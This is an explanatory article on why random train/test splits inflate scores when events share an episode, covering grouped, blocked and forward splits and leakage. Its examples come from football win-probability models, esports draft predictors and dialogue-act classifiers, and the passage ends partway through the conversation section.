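# Holding out whole episodes or random events: how to split data when events depend on one another

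## Why random splits can mislead when events are linked

A predictive model learns a rule from past examples, and its developers want to know how well that rule will work on new ones. They cannot measure this on the examples the model learned from, because a model that had memorised those would score perfectly and might still fail on everything else. So they train the model on one part of the data, the training data, and score it on the other part, the test data. The most common way to divide the data is a random split, which shuffles the examples and puts four fifths in the training data and one fifth in the test data.

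A single split leaves fewer examples to learn from, and its score depends on one shuffle. K-fold cross-validation eases both problems. The analyst divides the data into k equal parts, called folds, then trains the model on all but one fold and tests it on the one left out. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been the test data once. The final score is the average of the k results. Analysts usually set k to five or ten.

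Both methods assume that all examples come from the same process and that this process has no memory of what it produced before. *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, states this assumption and notes that it rarely holds in practice. An event is one item that the model has to predict, such as a play, a remark or a sensor reading. An episode is a bounded run of events that follow one another, such as a whole game, conversation or flight. Two plays from one game share the teams, the referee and the weather, so once one of them is in the training data, the other is no longer entirely new to the model.

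Whether a random split misleads depends on the prediction target, meaning the new cases that the score should describe. A league that will install a model for next season wants to know how it will do on games nobody has played yet. A broadcaster that retrains its model at half-time wants to know how it will do on the second half of the game in progress. Leakage is training information that the model would not have in the use the score should describe. Training on the first half of a game is therefore legitimate for the broadcaster, but it is leakage for the league if the second half of that game is in the test data. A group is the set of events that a split must keep on one side to prevent leakage. It is often one episode but can be larger, such as all the games of one team. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial with mostly biomedical examples,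 recommend deciding what will be new when the model goes into use before choosing the split.

### Five ways to split one game log

An analyst has a log of four games, A to D, played in that order, with eight plays in each. She wants to hold out a quarter of the 32 plays.

| Split | Test plays | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A3, A6, B1, B4, B7, C5, D2, D8 | Missing plays in games the model already knows |
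| Segment | The last two plays of every game | The end of a game whose beginning the model knows |
| Grouped | All of game B | A game the model has never seen |
| Blocked | B5 to C4, with B3–B4 and C5–C6 left out as a gap | A stretch of time at some distance from the training data |
| Forward | All of game D, after training on A to C | The next game |

Under the random split, every test play has between five and seven plays of its own game in the training data. The segment split no longer scatters test plays among training plays, but training still includes the first six plays of each test play's game. The blocked split removes the plays nearest to the test stretch, which helps when the resemblance between events fades with time. But plays B1 and B2 stay in training, so the training and test data still share anything common to all of game B. The forward split happens to keep games whole in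 this log, but a cut after D4 would have divided game D while still keeping the plays in time order.

*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) notes that, for data in time order, random folds can sometimes estimate how well a model fills in missing points, but many forecasting tasks call for blocked or forward splits.

A random split almost never keeps an episode together by luck. Guignard, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2024), in *Some combinatorics of data leakage induced by clusters*, worked out how many test items to expect with a companion in training. If n events fall into groups of equal size r, and chance picks k of them for testing, the expected share is

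1 − C(n−r, n−k) / C(n−1, n−k),

where C(a, b) counts the ways of choosing b items from a. The fraction after the minus sign is the probability that all r − 1 companions of a test event land in the test data too, which for a large data set is close to (k/n) to the power r − 1. With a fifth of the data held out, about 80 per cent of test events have a companion in training when events come in pairs, and about 96 per cent when they come in threes. With ten events per episode, the exceptions are roughly one in two million.

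### What the model gains from a familiar episode

A calculation shows how much those companions help prediction. Suppose each event's value is the sum of an overall mean, an episode effect shared by all ten events in the episode, and noise specific to that event. The episode effect and the noise each have variance 1, and nothing else about an event helps predict its value.

Suppose a random split puts two of an episode's ten events in the test data and leaves eight in training, which is the average result of holding out a fifth. The model predicts each test event by the mean of those eight. That mean is the sum of the overall mean, the episode effect and the average of eight noise terms, which has variance 1/8. The test event has the same overall mean and episode effect, plus its own noise with variance 1. The shared terms cancel when the prediction is subtracted from the true value, so the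 expected squared error is 1 + 1/8 = 1.125.

On a new episode the model has no earlier events to average, so the best it can do is predict the overall mean, which it can estimate almost exactly if it has seen many episodes. Its error then contains the whole episode effect as well as the noise, and the expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Judged by the random split, the model explains 44 per cent of the variance, but it explains none for new episodes because the episode effects it estimated do not carry over to them.

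Statisticians call this set-up a random-intercept model, and *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) makes the same distinction: a model can reuse its estimated cluster effects only when the prediction cases come from the same clusters. So 1.125 is a good answer for someone who will predict further events in known episodes. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the theory to classification and restates the condition: cross-validation is unbiased if the new cases are correlated with the training data in the same way as the test cases were.

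Inflation is how much better a score looks under a leaking split than under one that matches the target, here 2 − 1.125 = 0.875. With episode variance E, noise variance N and m companions in training, the inflation for this averaging model is E − N/m. Adding folds increases it slightly, because holding out one event at a time leaves nine companions in training and lowers the error to 1.111. Repeating the random split many times only gives a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity, as Baygin and colleagues stress. If the episode effect is weak, say E = 0.1 with N still 1, the model scores 1.125 on familiar episodes and 1.1 on new ones. The advantage vanishes because the noise in an average of eight events adds about as much error as knowing the episode effect removes.

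### Three conditions for inflation

The arithmetic suggests when to worry. A random split inflates the score when

- events within an episode depend on one another in what the model has to predict,
- the model can recognise the episode, or a neighbouring event, from its inputs, and
- the prediction target is new episodes.

Karim and Hossain (2026), in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, used a simulation to test the role of dependence and recognition. They built populations of 400 clusters with 60 people each, drew 60 whole clusters, and fitted a model to predict a yes-or-no outcome. They compared the model's true performance on the clusters not drawn with two cross-validation scores, one from random folds and one from folds of whole clusters. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance,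 1 is perfect). They measured dependence by the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between clusters (0.5 in the episode example above), and computed it for the model's own predictions.

As that correlation rose, the random folds became optimistic, by 0.011 at a correlation of 0.39 and by 0.024 at 0.62, while folds of whole clusters gave estimates close to the true value. A cluster effect on the outcome produced no optimism when it left no trace in the predictors, because the model then had no information about which cluster a person came from. Predictors that differed between clusters without a matching effect on the outcome produced almost none either, since identifying the cluster did not help predict the outcome. Of the three kinds of model, random forests, which combine many decision trees and can pick out small pockets of the data, showed the most optimism.

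Karim and Hossain then examined three American health surveys with 4,152 to 32,980 respondents. The correlation in the model's predictions was only 0.02 to 0.04, and the two kinds of fold never differed by more than 0.004 in AUROC. In a survey of high-school students, clustering and weighting had inflated the variance of a simple average about eighteenfold, but the AUROC difference was still below 0.001. Karim and Hossain suggest requiring whole-cluster folds once the correlation reaches about 0.1. They concede that their diagnostic, which relies on a linear model, may understate what a tree-based model can exploit, so a low value is less reassuring for flexible models.

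A model can recognize an episode even if no column names it. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) describes data where the combination of port, berth and mooring date almost determined the answer. When the rows were split at random, 97 per cent of the test berthings shared this combination with a berthing in the training set. The problem is easy to miss because the columns that define such a group are sometimes lost when analysts join their tables. Deleting an identifier does not prevent the problem if several harmless-looking features together still identify the group.

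Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns cases with the same dependence. Random folds can then be valid. Otherwise, the distortion can be large. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 30 people each contribute 20 stretches of brain recording. Accuracy is 97.0 per cent when single stretches are assigned to random folds and 71.0 per cent when the test holds out one whole person at a time. In another example, with two eye scans from each of 200 patients, accuracy falls from 95.0 to 81.5 per cent when both eyes from each patient are kept on the same side of the split. Baygin and colleagues set these numbers by hand for teaching, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the drop usually is.

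### How leakage became a reproducibility problem

In 2012, Kaufman and colleagues formally defined leakage in terms of which information about the answer a model may legitimately have. For some years, follow-up work mainly concerned engineering and prediction contests. Contests have a built-in defence because the organiser keeps the test data from competitors. Scientists usually have the whole data set while building a model, and the model's score is the evidence for their scientific claim, so an inflated score can undermine the finding.

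Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields and found leakage in every one, affecting 294 papers, which they regard as a lower bound. They sorted the errors into eight types, from having no test set to testing on the same people the model had trained on. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. None of these claims could be reproduced, and after correction the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Most of the errors in those papers were of other types, such as using the training and test data together to fill in missing values.

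Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* keeps a running list of papers affected by leakage, which had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Dependence between training and test data is a recurring problem in the list. A 2012 review in molecular biology found it in 42 of 59 papers, and a 2019 review of satellite imaging found it in 17 of 17. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 *Nature* paper on cancer that was cited over 600 times before anyone found its leakage.

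One response was the *REFORMS* checklist (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), in which 19 researchers drew up 32 questions for authors, referees and journals. One module deals with leakage. The first question is which population the authors' claim is about. That population is the prediction target, and a referee cannot judge any split without knowing it.

### The grouped procedure

When the target is new episodes, the remedy is a grouped split, which must be kept throughout the analysis because leakage can re-enter at almost any later step.

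1. Assign whole episodes to folds. Give every event its episode's number and let the assignment depend on that number alone. If outcomes are unbalanced, balance them across folds as far as whole episodes allow, and accept uneven folds before dividing an episode.

2. Cut windows only afterwards. Many models take short overlapping stretches of a recording as input. A window covering seconds 0 to 10 shares nine seconds with the one covering 1 to 11, so an analyst who cuts first and shuffles later puts near-copies on both sides. The same goes for altered copies that analysts make to enlarge a data set.

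3. Fit all preprocessing on the training folds, then apply it unchanged to the test fold. This covers averages for rescaling, rules for filling gaps and the choice of features. How much a slip costs depends on the step. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons on eight data sets without any grouping and found that rescaling or filling gaps on all the data changed AUROC by about a tenth of a percentage point or less. Choosing features with the test answers in view added 1.93 points on average, and copying a fifth of the test cases into training added 1.52. The copies helped random forests far more (2.55 points) than logistic regression (0.65). *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 data sets, likewise sorts leakage by mechanism: estimation, selection or memorisation.

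4. Tune in inner grouped folds. Most models have settings that the analyst chooses by trial, and choosing them on the test fold turns that fold into training data. So the analyst divides the training episodes again, picks the settings on these inner folds, refits the model on all the training episodes and scores the outer fold once. Ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings mean 1,010 model fits. The inner folds need grouping as much as the outer ones do.

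5. Score the held-out episodes and state the weighting. Pooling all events gives long episodes more influence, while averaging the episodes' own scores treats each alike. Baygin and colleagues give an example with test folds of 10 and 90 cases, where accuracy is 85.0 per cent if one averages the folds and 81.0 per cent if one pools the cases. Scores for single episodes deserve a place too. In their 30-person case the average of 71 per cent hides a range from 50 to 95.

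6. Compute uncertainty over episodes. Draw whole episodes at random with replacement, recompute the score, repeat this many times and report the spread.

Random splits can mislead during tuning even when the final test is properly grouped. Guignard and colleagues describe an analyst who wants to predict the yield of six wheat varieties in growing conditions the model has not met. The data have three replicates of each variety in each of 23 environments, 414 measurements in all. The analyst sets six environments aside for the final test but tunes on random folds of the rest. The model predicts from the most similar training cases, and tuning on random folds favours using just one, since the training data usually include another replicate of the same variety in the same environment. The tuning error is 89, but the error on the unseen environments is 636, compared with 304 for simply predicting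 the average yield. The final test reveals the problem only after the analyst has chosen the model.

Uncertainty calculated over episodes is often much wider than the number of events suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the dependent ones. For N events in episodes of about m events each, with intraclass correlation ρ, it is roughly N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). In the episode example, 1,000 events from 100 episodes have an effective sample size of about 182. Baygin and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 600 stretches of recording, 20 from each person and with a correlation of 0.6, have an effective sample size of about 48. Since nobody knows ρ precisely, they advise using the number of people as the main guide to how much evidence there is.

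The spread between folds is not a reliable measure of uncertainty, because the folds share most of their training data. The same tutorial compares two algorithms over 50 paired resamples in which one leads by 2.5 points on average. A standard t-test that treats the resamples as independent gives p = 0.000055. Correcting for the overlap in training data gives p = 0.091, which most researchers would not consider statistically significant.

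These splits don't need special software. In scikit-learn, `GroupKFold` makes folds of whole groups, `StratifiedGroupKFold` also tries to balance the outcomes, `LeaveOneGroupOut` holds out one group at a time, and `GroupShuffleSplit` draws repeated random samples of groups. `TimeSeriesSplit` makes forward splits, with an optional gap, but ignores groups. Grouped folds usually require no more model fits than random ones. The obstacle is habit, because analysts are used to `train_test_split`, the library's most convenient function, which cannot take groups into account, and plain `KFold`, which ignores them. `KFold` also leaves the data in their stored order unless the analyst asks for a shuffle. If a log is sorted by game, each fold is therefore a long contiguous stretch, and most games stay whole. Shuffling seems like good practice, but it scatters each game's events across folds.

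## Football and video games: events that share one result

A win-probability model estimates, at any point in a game, the chance that the team with the ball will win. Bettors use it to price bets during play, and analysts of American football use it to judge whether a team should kick or try for the remaining yards on fourth down, usually its last chance to keep the ball. Analysts can't observe this probability, only who won, so they fit the model to old games and label each play 1 if the team with the ball won and 0 if it lost. One team's plays in a game therefore all have the same label, and its opponent's plays have the opposite one. A game of about 150 plays adds about 150 rows to the data but only one result.

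### How a random split gives the result away

The model's inputs usually include the score difference, the time left, the position of the ball and the point spread, which is the winning margin bookmakers expected before kick-off. The spread stays the same all game, the score changes only now and then, and the clock often moves by less than a minute between plays, so neighbouring plays have almost identical inputs. In the opening minutes, many games also have similar inputs, so the model cannot distinguish between them. By the last quarter, a particular combination of spread, lead and total points may fit only a handful of games.

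Many of these models consist of decision trees. A single tree sorts plays into small bins by their inputs and predicts the share of wins among the training plays in each bin. Suppose one bin holds 30 training plays. One game, won by the team with the ball, supplies 25 of them, and other games supply the remaining five, of which three are wins. The tree predicts 28/30, or 0.93, for that bin. Under a random split, the test plays from that one game land in the same bin and are all wins, so their squared error is only about 0.004. If a new game reaches the same situation and the true chance of winning is 0.6, a forecast of 0.93 has an expected squared error of 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the correct forecast and 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. As with the wheat varieties, tuning on random folds would make this worse, here by favouring even smaller bins.

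In Open Source Football's *NFL win probability from scratch using xgboost in R* (2021), the analyst Baldwin keeps every play of a game in one fold for this reason. He warns that anyone who doesn't will get "a very bad surprise" when predicting new games. He had earlier held out whole seasons for nflfastR, a free package of data and models for the National Football League (NFL), because he had not yet found an easy way to split by game. Open Source Football's *nflfastR EP, WP, CP xYAC, and xPass models* (2020) describes this kind of check for a related model, which predicts the next score. For each of the 20 seasons from 2000 to 2019, the developers fitted the model to the other 19 and compared its forecasts with what happened. The shared label only requires keeping each game's plays together, but holding out whole seasons also keeps together whatever else the games of one year have in common.

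Academic work on the same data also splits by game. In *Analytics, have some humility*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) compared several models on NFL games from 2006 to 2021. They held out a random half of the games for testing and split the rest in half again to tune the models. They scored the forecasts by log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily and for which lower is better. Their own model scored 0.440 and Baldwin's 0.476, compared with 0.609 for a model that used only the point spread and 0.693 for a coin flip. The test games were not used in training, but a game from 2010 could be in the test half while games from 2015 were in training.

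### A simplified football with known odds

Real football data can't show how much the shared results harm a model's estimates, because the true probabilities are unknown. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) therefore uses a simpler, invented game. The ball starts at position 2 on a field that runs from 0 to 4, and each play moves it one step left or right with equal chance. Team one scores a point if the ball reaches 0, and team two scores if it reaches 4. The ball then returns to position 2. The game ends after 56 plays, the average number of first-down plays in a real game, and a coin flip settles a tie.

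In this game the true win probability follows from dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end. After the last play, team one's probability is 1 if it leads, 0.5 if the score is tied and 0 if it trails. Before any earlier play, the probability is the average over the two situations that the play can lead to:

W(t, x, s) = ½ W(t+1, x−1, s) + ½ W(t+1, x+1, s),

where t is the number of the next play, x the position of the ball and s team one's lead. If a step reaches 0 or 4, the ball returns to position 2 and the lead rises or falls by one. Take a tied game with the ball at position 1 and one play left. Half the time team one scores and wins, and half the time the game goes to the coin, so its probability is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

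Brill and colleagues controlled the dependence through K, the number of plays they kept at random from each simulated game. They held the total near 229,656 plays, about the size of the real data set of first downs. With K = 1, every play comes from a different game, so the results are independent. With K = 3, the plays come from 76,552 games. With K = 56, they come from 4,101 games, as in the real data, and all 56 plays from a game share one result.

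For each setting they generated 100 training sets and fitted XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then compared the model's forecasts with the true probabilities for one play from each of 10,000 new games. The error rose linearly with K, though the number of rows stayed the same.

They then estimated the effective sample size for three amounts of data.

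| Games in the data | Plays in the data | Independent plays with the same accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,050 (8 seasons) | 114,800 | about 36,100 | 31% |
| 4,101 (16 seasons) | 229,656 | about 128,300 | 56% |
| 8,202 (32 seasons) | 459,312 | about 387,000 | 84% |

Brill and colleagues sum up the middle row by saying that analysts have eight seasons' worth of independent results instead of sixteen. They expect the share to be lower in real football, which has far more possible situations. The exact percentages need some caution because they come from smooth curves fitted to the simulated errors, and the error measure is unusual. Brill and colleagues use "squared bias" to mean the average squared distance between a fitted model and the truth, which already includes the variance, and then add the variance again. The shares might be different under the usual definition.

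The formula N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) from the previous section would have given a very different answer. Because all the labels in a game are the same, it would count each game as one observation, 4,101 in all, and the share it gives would not depend on the number of games. But the formula describes how precisely one can estimate an average, while the model estimates a whole function. In the same game, a tied play in the second minute and a play near the end with a two-point lead have the same label, but they give the model information about different situations. Plays from one game repeat each other mainly when they fall in similar situations.

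This is also why an analyst should not throw plays away to restore independence. Brill and colleagues compared a model trained on all 56 plays of every game with one trained on a single random play from each, and the model trained on all the plays was much more accurate. The best results came from training on one play per game from 56 times as many games, but no football league can supply that many. A board-game program can get closer because it can generate games by playing against itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review, describes how the developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained a network to predict the winner from a board position. When they used full games, the network memorised results because successive positions in a game are so similar. They instead had the program play against itself and collected 30 million distinct positions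 from varied games.

### Why resampling has to be by game

Brill and colleagues also tested how well the bootstrap (resampling with replacement) captures the uncertainty of the forecasts. They refitted the model on 101 resampled data sets and built intervals meant to contain the true win probability 90 per cent of the time.

| What they drew at random | Intervals containing the true probability | Average width (percentage points) |
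|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 |
| Whole games, then plays within each game | 76% | 4.2 |
| The same, with only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 |

Drawing single plays treats 56 copies of one result as 56 separate results, and it gave the narrowest and least reliable intervals. Drawing whole games gave better intervals, but they were still not reliable enough. Brill and colleagues attribute this to the bootstrap, which can only reuse games already in the data. They reached 90 per cent coverage by drawing fewer games, but they could find the right fraction only because they knew the true probabilities. To do the same on real data, an analyst would need a realistic football simulator, and one person they spoke to had spent eight months building one.

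For a fourth-down play in a 2023 game between the Patriots and the Colts, Baldwin's model favoured going for it over a field goal by 3.6 percentage points of win probability, which his chart labelled a strong recommendation. The simulation suggests that a single forecast can be uncertain by about that much in either direction. The difference between two forecasts from one model may be less uncertain than either forecast alone, because some of their errors cancel. The simulation therefore doesn't refute the recommendation, but the word "strong" is hard to defend without an interval computed by resampling whole games.

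Cricket has the same structure, since up to 120 balls in a short-format run chase share one result. If their errors were perfectly correlated, treating the balls as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 11, the square root of 120. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026), a study of the Indian Premier League, treats differences between models of less than about half a percentage point per ball as within the uncertainty caused by this dependence. In other sports data, shorter sequences share an outcome. Brill and colleagues point to expected-points models, where a run of plays shares the next score, and tracking data, where every frame of a play shares the yards gained.

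The football simulation measures how much dependence in the training data harms a model. It does not compare random with grouped splits, because Brill and colleagues always tested on fresh games. No published study seems to have scored one win-probability model both ways, so we don't know how much random splits inflate scores in football, though the mechanism is clear. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) provides the closest measurement, from software. A model that ranked lines of code by how long they would survive scored 0.83 when the data was split by file, and 0.77 when lines removed in the same event were kept together.

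### Form that contains other games' results

Putting all events from a game in the same split keeps their shared label from leaking between training and test data. This is not enough when the inputs for one game include the results of other games, as they usually do in models that forecast the winner before a game starts.

Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, give a clear case. League of Legends is a video game played by two teams of five. Their data cover 5,135 professional games between 74 teams from 2024 to 2026, with one row per game, so no two rows share a label. Their model predicts the winner from each team's recent form, a lasting strength for each team and, where the rules make it vary, which team picks its characters first. After each game, the form changes by the rule

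new form = (1 − λ) × old form + λ × result,

where the result is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and λ sets how quickly old games fade. They keep separate forms for the two sides of the map.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and a team's form before its tenth game on one side is 0.2. A win raises it to 0.44 and a loss lowers it to −0.16, so the team's form before game eleven reveals the result of game ten. If random folds put game ten in the test data and game eleven in the training data, the training inputs contain the test result. The model would also estimate the team's lasting strength from games played after the one it has to predict. Keeping each game whole within a fold would not prevent these leaks.

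For this reason Guan and Tung call ordinary random cross-validation invalid for comparing models here. They train on the oldest 80 per cent of games and test on the rest, and also refit the model before each new game (a later section explains this procedure). They choose the model's settings with an inner split in time order, fitting on the first 75 per cent of the training games and comparing settings on the last 25 per cent.

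They do not report results from random folds, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Their margins suggest that even a small leak would matter. They score forecasts by the average squared error, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50 per cent gets 0.25. On the later games, their model scores 0.2261, a more complicated model of their own scores 0.2274, and an older method based only on recent form scores 0.2382. A leak worth 0.002 could change which of their two models looks better.

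A split by time also needs accurate timestamps. The start times in Guan and Tung's source were sometimes wrong by several hours, so they timed each game by the first frame of its recorded data. They also compared their forecasts with betting prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. If they had used a later time, some prices would have come from after the result was known, and the market's forecasts would have looked perfect.

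They allow random folds in one place, a side check on the final step that adjusts their more complicated model's probabilities. They estimated the step's two parameters on five random folds of the training games, ignoring time order, and the score improved from 0.2274 to 0.2263. Every game in those folds had finished before the first test game, so no information from the test period could reach the model.

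Soccer forecasters build inputs in a similar way. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (Bunker, Yeung and Fujii, 2024) describes a successful entry in a 2017 contest that averaged features over a team's previous nine matches, while others used ratings that change after every match. With nine-match averages, one result can enter a team's inputs for each of its next nine games. Competitors trained on more than 216,000 past matches and predicted 206 that had not yet been played, so the results they had to predict could not have entered their training inputs.

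### Win rates that include the game being predicted

An average over all games can leak less visibly. In Heroes of the Storm, another game for two teams of five, the teams take turns before the match choosing ten characters, called heroes, and banning six others from a pool of 90. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict the winner from this draft, using 1.94 million ranked games and keeping each game on one side of the split. Besides the heroes, the network's inputs included 86 features, many based on past results, such as how often a hero wins and how well two heroes do together.

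If two heroes have won five of nine games together, winning a tenth makes their joint win rate 60 per cent, and losing it makes the rate 50 per cent. Computing the rate on all the training games therefore puts part of each game's result into the input. For a pair with 1,000 games the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, so rare combinations and small data sets leak most. The network learns to rely too heavily on small differences in these statistics, which don't include the results of the new games it is later used on.

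Segan and colleagues prevent this by computing the statistics out of fold. They divide the training games into five parts and compute each game's statistics only from the other four. For games outside the training data, they use statistics from all the training games.

To measure the leak, they divided their games by a fixed rule into halves A and B. They trained networks and computed statistics only on A, then tested on B. They also recorded each network's accuracy on its own validation games, which came from A. The calibration slope in the last column is the factor that the forecasts' log-odds must be multiplied by to match the actual results. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the network is overconfident.

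| How they computed the statistics | Games | Accuracy on its own validation games | Accuracy on half B | Calibration slope on half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each game's own result included, an eighth of A | 119,000 | 67.8% | 53.3% | 0.17 |
| Each game's own result included, all of A | 952,000 | 59.7% | 56.2% | 0.62 |
| Out of fold, all of A | 952,000 | 56.2% | 57.0% | 1.02 |
| No statistics, only the heroes' identities | 952,000 | 56.5% | 57.1% | 1.04 |

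With the smaller data set, the network looked 14.5 points better than it was. With all of A the gap was 3.5 points, and the network was still badly overconfident. If the forecasts have no other bias, a forecast of 70 per cent corresponds to a real chance of about 54 per cent at a calibration slope of 0.17, and about 63 per cent at 0.62. The out-of-fold statistics removed the overconfidence, but the network was no more accurate than one that knew only which heroes were on each team. Changing the network's size or training time almost never moved accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so how the statistics were computed mattered more than the network's design.

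The leak did further damage when a program used the network to choose teams. Segan and colleagues searched for the draft that the network rated highest, and scored the same drafts with separate models trained on half B. With sixteen times as much computation for the search, the leaking network's estimate of its own drafts rose from 75.4 to 83.4 per cent, while the separate models' estimate rose only from 64.4 to 67.1. With out-of-fold statistics, the two estimates rose by similar amounts, from 68.0 to 74.0 for the network and from 66.0 to 72.1 for the separate models. Comparing several networks did not expose the problem, because four networks trained on the same leaking statistics shared the same error and differed from each other by less than one percentage point.

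Public statistics can leak in the same way. Segan and colleagues also used tables of win rates from a community website to measure how well a team's heroes fit together. On test games whose results were already in those tables, teams in the top tenth by this measure won 11.3 percentage points more often than teams in the bottom tenth. On games played after the tables were made, the gap was 8.8 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two sets of games.

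Once the statistics were clean, splitting by whole games gave a close estimate of accuracy in later use. The final network correctly predicted 57.5 per cent of held-out games from the same period and 56.8 per cent of 260,539 games uploaded afterwards. Its accuracy fell to 55.4 per cent on 11,034 games from an amateur league, where fixed teams draft together. This drop reflects a different population of games, so no split of the ranked games could have revealed it.

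### Two records of one match

A data set sometimes contains the same game twice. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play Super Smash Bros. Melee, a two-player fighting game, by imitating people. The models learned to predict a player's next controller input from the game so far. Each of the 839,942 recorded matches gave two training sequences, one from each player's point of view.

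The two sequences describe the same fight, and both contain the positions, damage and movements of both characters. If the split treated them as separate examples, the test could consist largely of fights the model had already trained on from the other player's side. Janati and colleagues therefore keep both players' records together and assign whole matches with a hash, a fixed rule that turns a match into a number and always sends it to the same part of the data. About 98 per cent of matches go to training, one per cent to validation and one per cent to the final test. Each training window of 256 frames comes from a single match.

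Before splitting, they remove duplicate files and then any replays whose contents are identical after processing. Otherwise, a second copy of a match under another name could land on the other side of the split. The collection is so large that one per cent of it provides about 8,500 matches for validation, from which they take one window per player.

The split does not separate players, so someone who plays hundreds of ranked matches can appear in both training and testing, and a model could learn that person's habits. Splitting by player would be difficult because the replays are anonymised. The held-out score therefore measures performance on new matches from a similar pool of players, which is reasonable for choosing between versions of the model. It is a weaker measure of how well the model would imitate someone whose style is absent from the training data.

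## Conversations: predicting the next move from the previous one

In a football game, one team's plays all have the same label, so a leaked play from that team always has the right label. In a conversation, each turn has its own label, which may differ from the previous turn's. A leaked neighbouring turn therefore has the right label only some of the time, so a random split can lower a score as well as raise it.

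The label here is the dialogue act, which is what a turn does in a conversation, such as asking a question, making an offer or confirming a booking. Developers of dialogue systems train models to predict the next act from the turns before it. They usually cut each conversation into overlapping windows, so that the model sees five utterances and predicts the act of the next turn. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when windows from a test conversation get into the training data.

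### Why copying a neighbour can help or hurt

Suppose a model predicts the act of each turn in a meeting from the previous five turns, and someone gives information in turns 6 and 7 and makes a suggestion in turn 8. To predict turn 7, the model sees turns 2 to 6. The window for turn 6 covers turns 1 to 5, so the two windows share four turns. If the earlier window is in the training data, a model that looks for similar text will find it and copy its label, "inform", which is correct. To predict turn 8, the model sees turns 3 to 7, and the most similar training window may be the one for turn 7, which is also labelled "inform". Copying that label is wrong because turn 8 is a suggestion.

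Amini and colleagues call a turn a continuation if it has the same act as the previous labelled turn, and a transition if the act changes. A random split that uses 80 per cent of windows for training puts a test window's predecessor there four times out of five. If the model copies that label, it gains on continuations and loses on transitions. The effect on the overall score is

total effect = p × (effect on continuations) + (1 − p) × (effect on transitions),

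where p is the share of continuations. The first effect is positive and the second negative, so the total can have either sign.

The share p was small in all three collections of English conversations that they used:

- 0.135 in SGD, where crowd workers wrote out simulated conversations with a digital assistant,
- 0.099 in STAR, where one crowd worker played the assistant for another, and
- 0.232 in AMI, which consists of recorded meetings.

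The meetings provide a worked case. For one simple model, having the neighbour's row in training raised the score by 0.2209 on continuations and lowered it by 0.0722 on transitions. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct act, so that probability rose by about 25 per cent on continuations and fell by about 7 per cent on transitions. The total effect is

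0.232 × 0.2209 − 0.768 × 0.0722 = 0.0512 − 0.0554 = −0.0042,

which corresponds to a fall in probability of less than half a per cent. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the leak did nothing. The two parts would cancel exactly if 24.6 per cent of turns were continuations, and the meetings happen to be close to that.

### Adding one row at random

The official splits of all three collections keep each conversation or meeting entirely on one side of the split, so Amini and colleagues had to create the leak themselves. They wanted to measure the effect of the adjacent row alone. Comparing a random split with a grouped one would not have isolated it, because a random split puts both near and distant windows from the test conversation into the training data.

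They divided the conversations into five folds and the test turns of each fold into four random groups. For each group they trained two models. One learned only from other conversations, and the other had some of those training rows replaced with windows from the other three groups of test turns. The replacements had matching labels, so both models had the same amount of training data and nearly the same mix of acts. They repeated this five times with new random groups, so a turn's neighbour was in the training data in only some repeats. They estimated the effect by comparing each turn with itself across the repeats, adjusting for the following row and for the number of other rows from the same conversation.

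Their main model was a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs. They scored SGD from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model ranks the correct acts above all others, and they scored the other two collections by the logarithm described above. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula to their estimates.

| Collection | Share of continuations | Effect on continuations | Effect on transitions | Weighted total |
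|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.135 | +0.0285 | −0.0129 | −0.0073 |
| STAR | 0.099 | +0.1286 | −0.0492 | −0.0316 |
| AMI | 0.232 | +0.2209 | −0.0722 | −0.0042 |

Several controls show that the adjacent row is responsible for the effect, not general familiarity with the conversation. The first was a placebo row, the nearest earlier window from the same conversation that shared no turns with the test window. Its effect on continuations was close to zero in all three collections (0.0001, 0.0041 and 0.0070).

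They then trained further models without the rows directly before and after each test turn. This cut the gain on continuations by 93 per cent in SGD and 84 per cent in the other two datasets. Removing the same number of rows with matching labels from elsewhere in the conversation changed the gain by at most 2 per cent.

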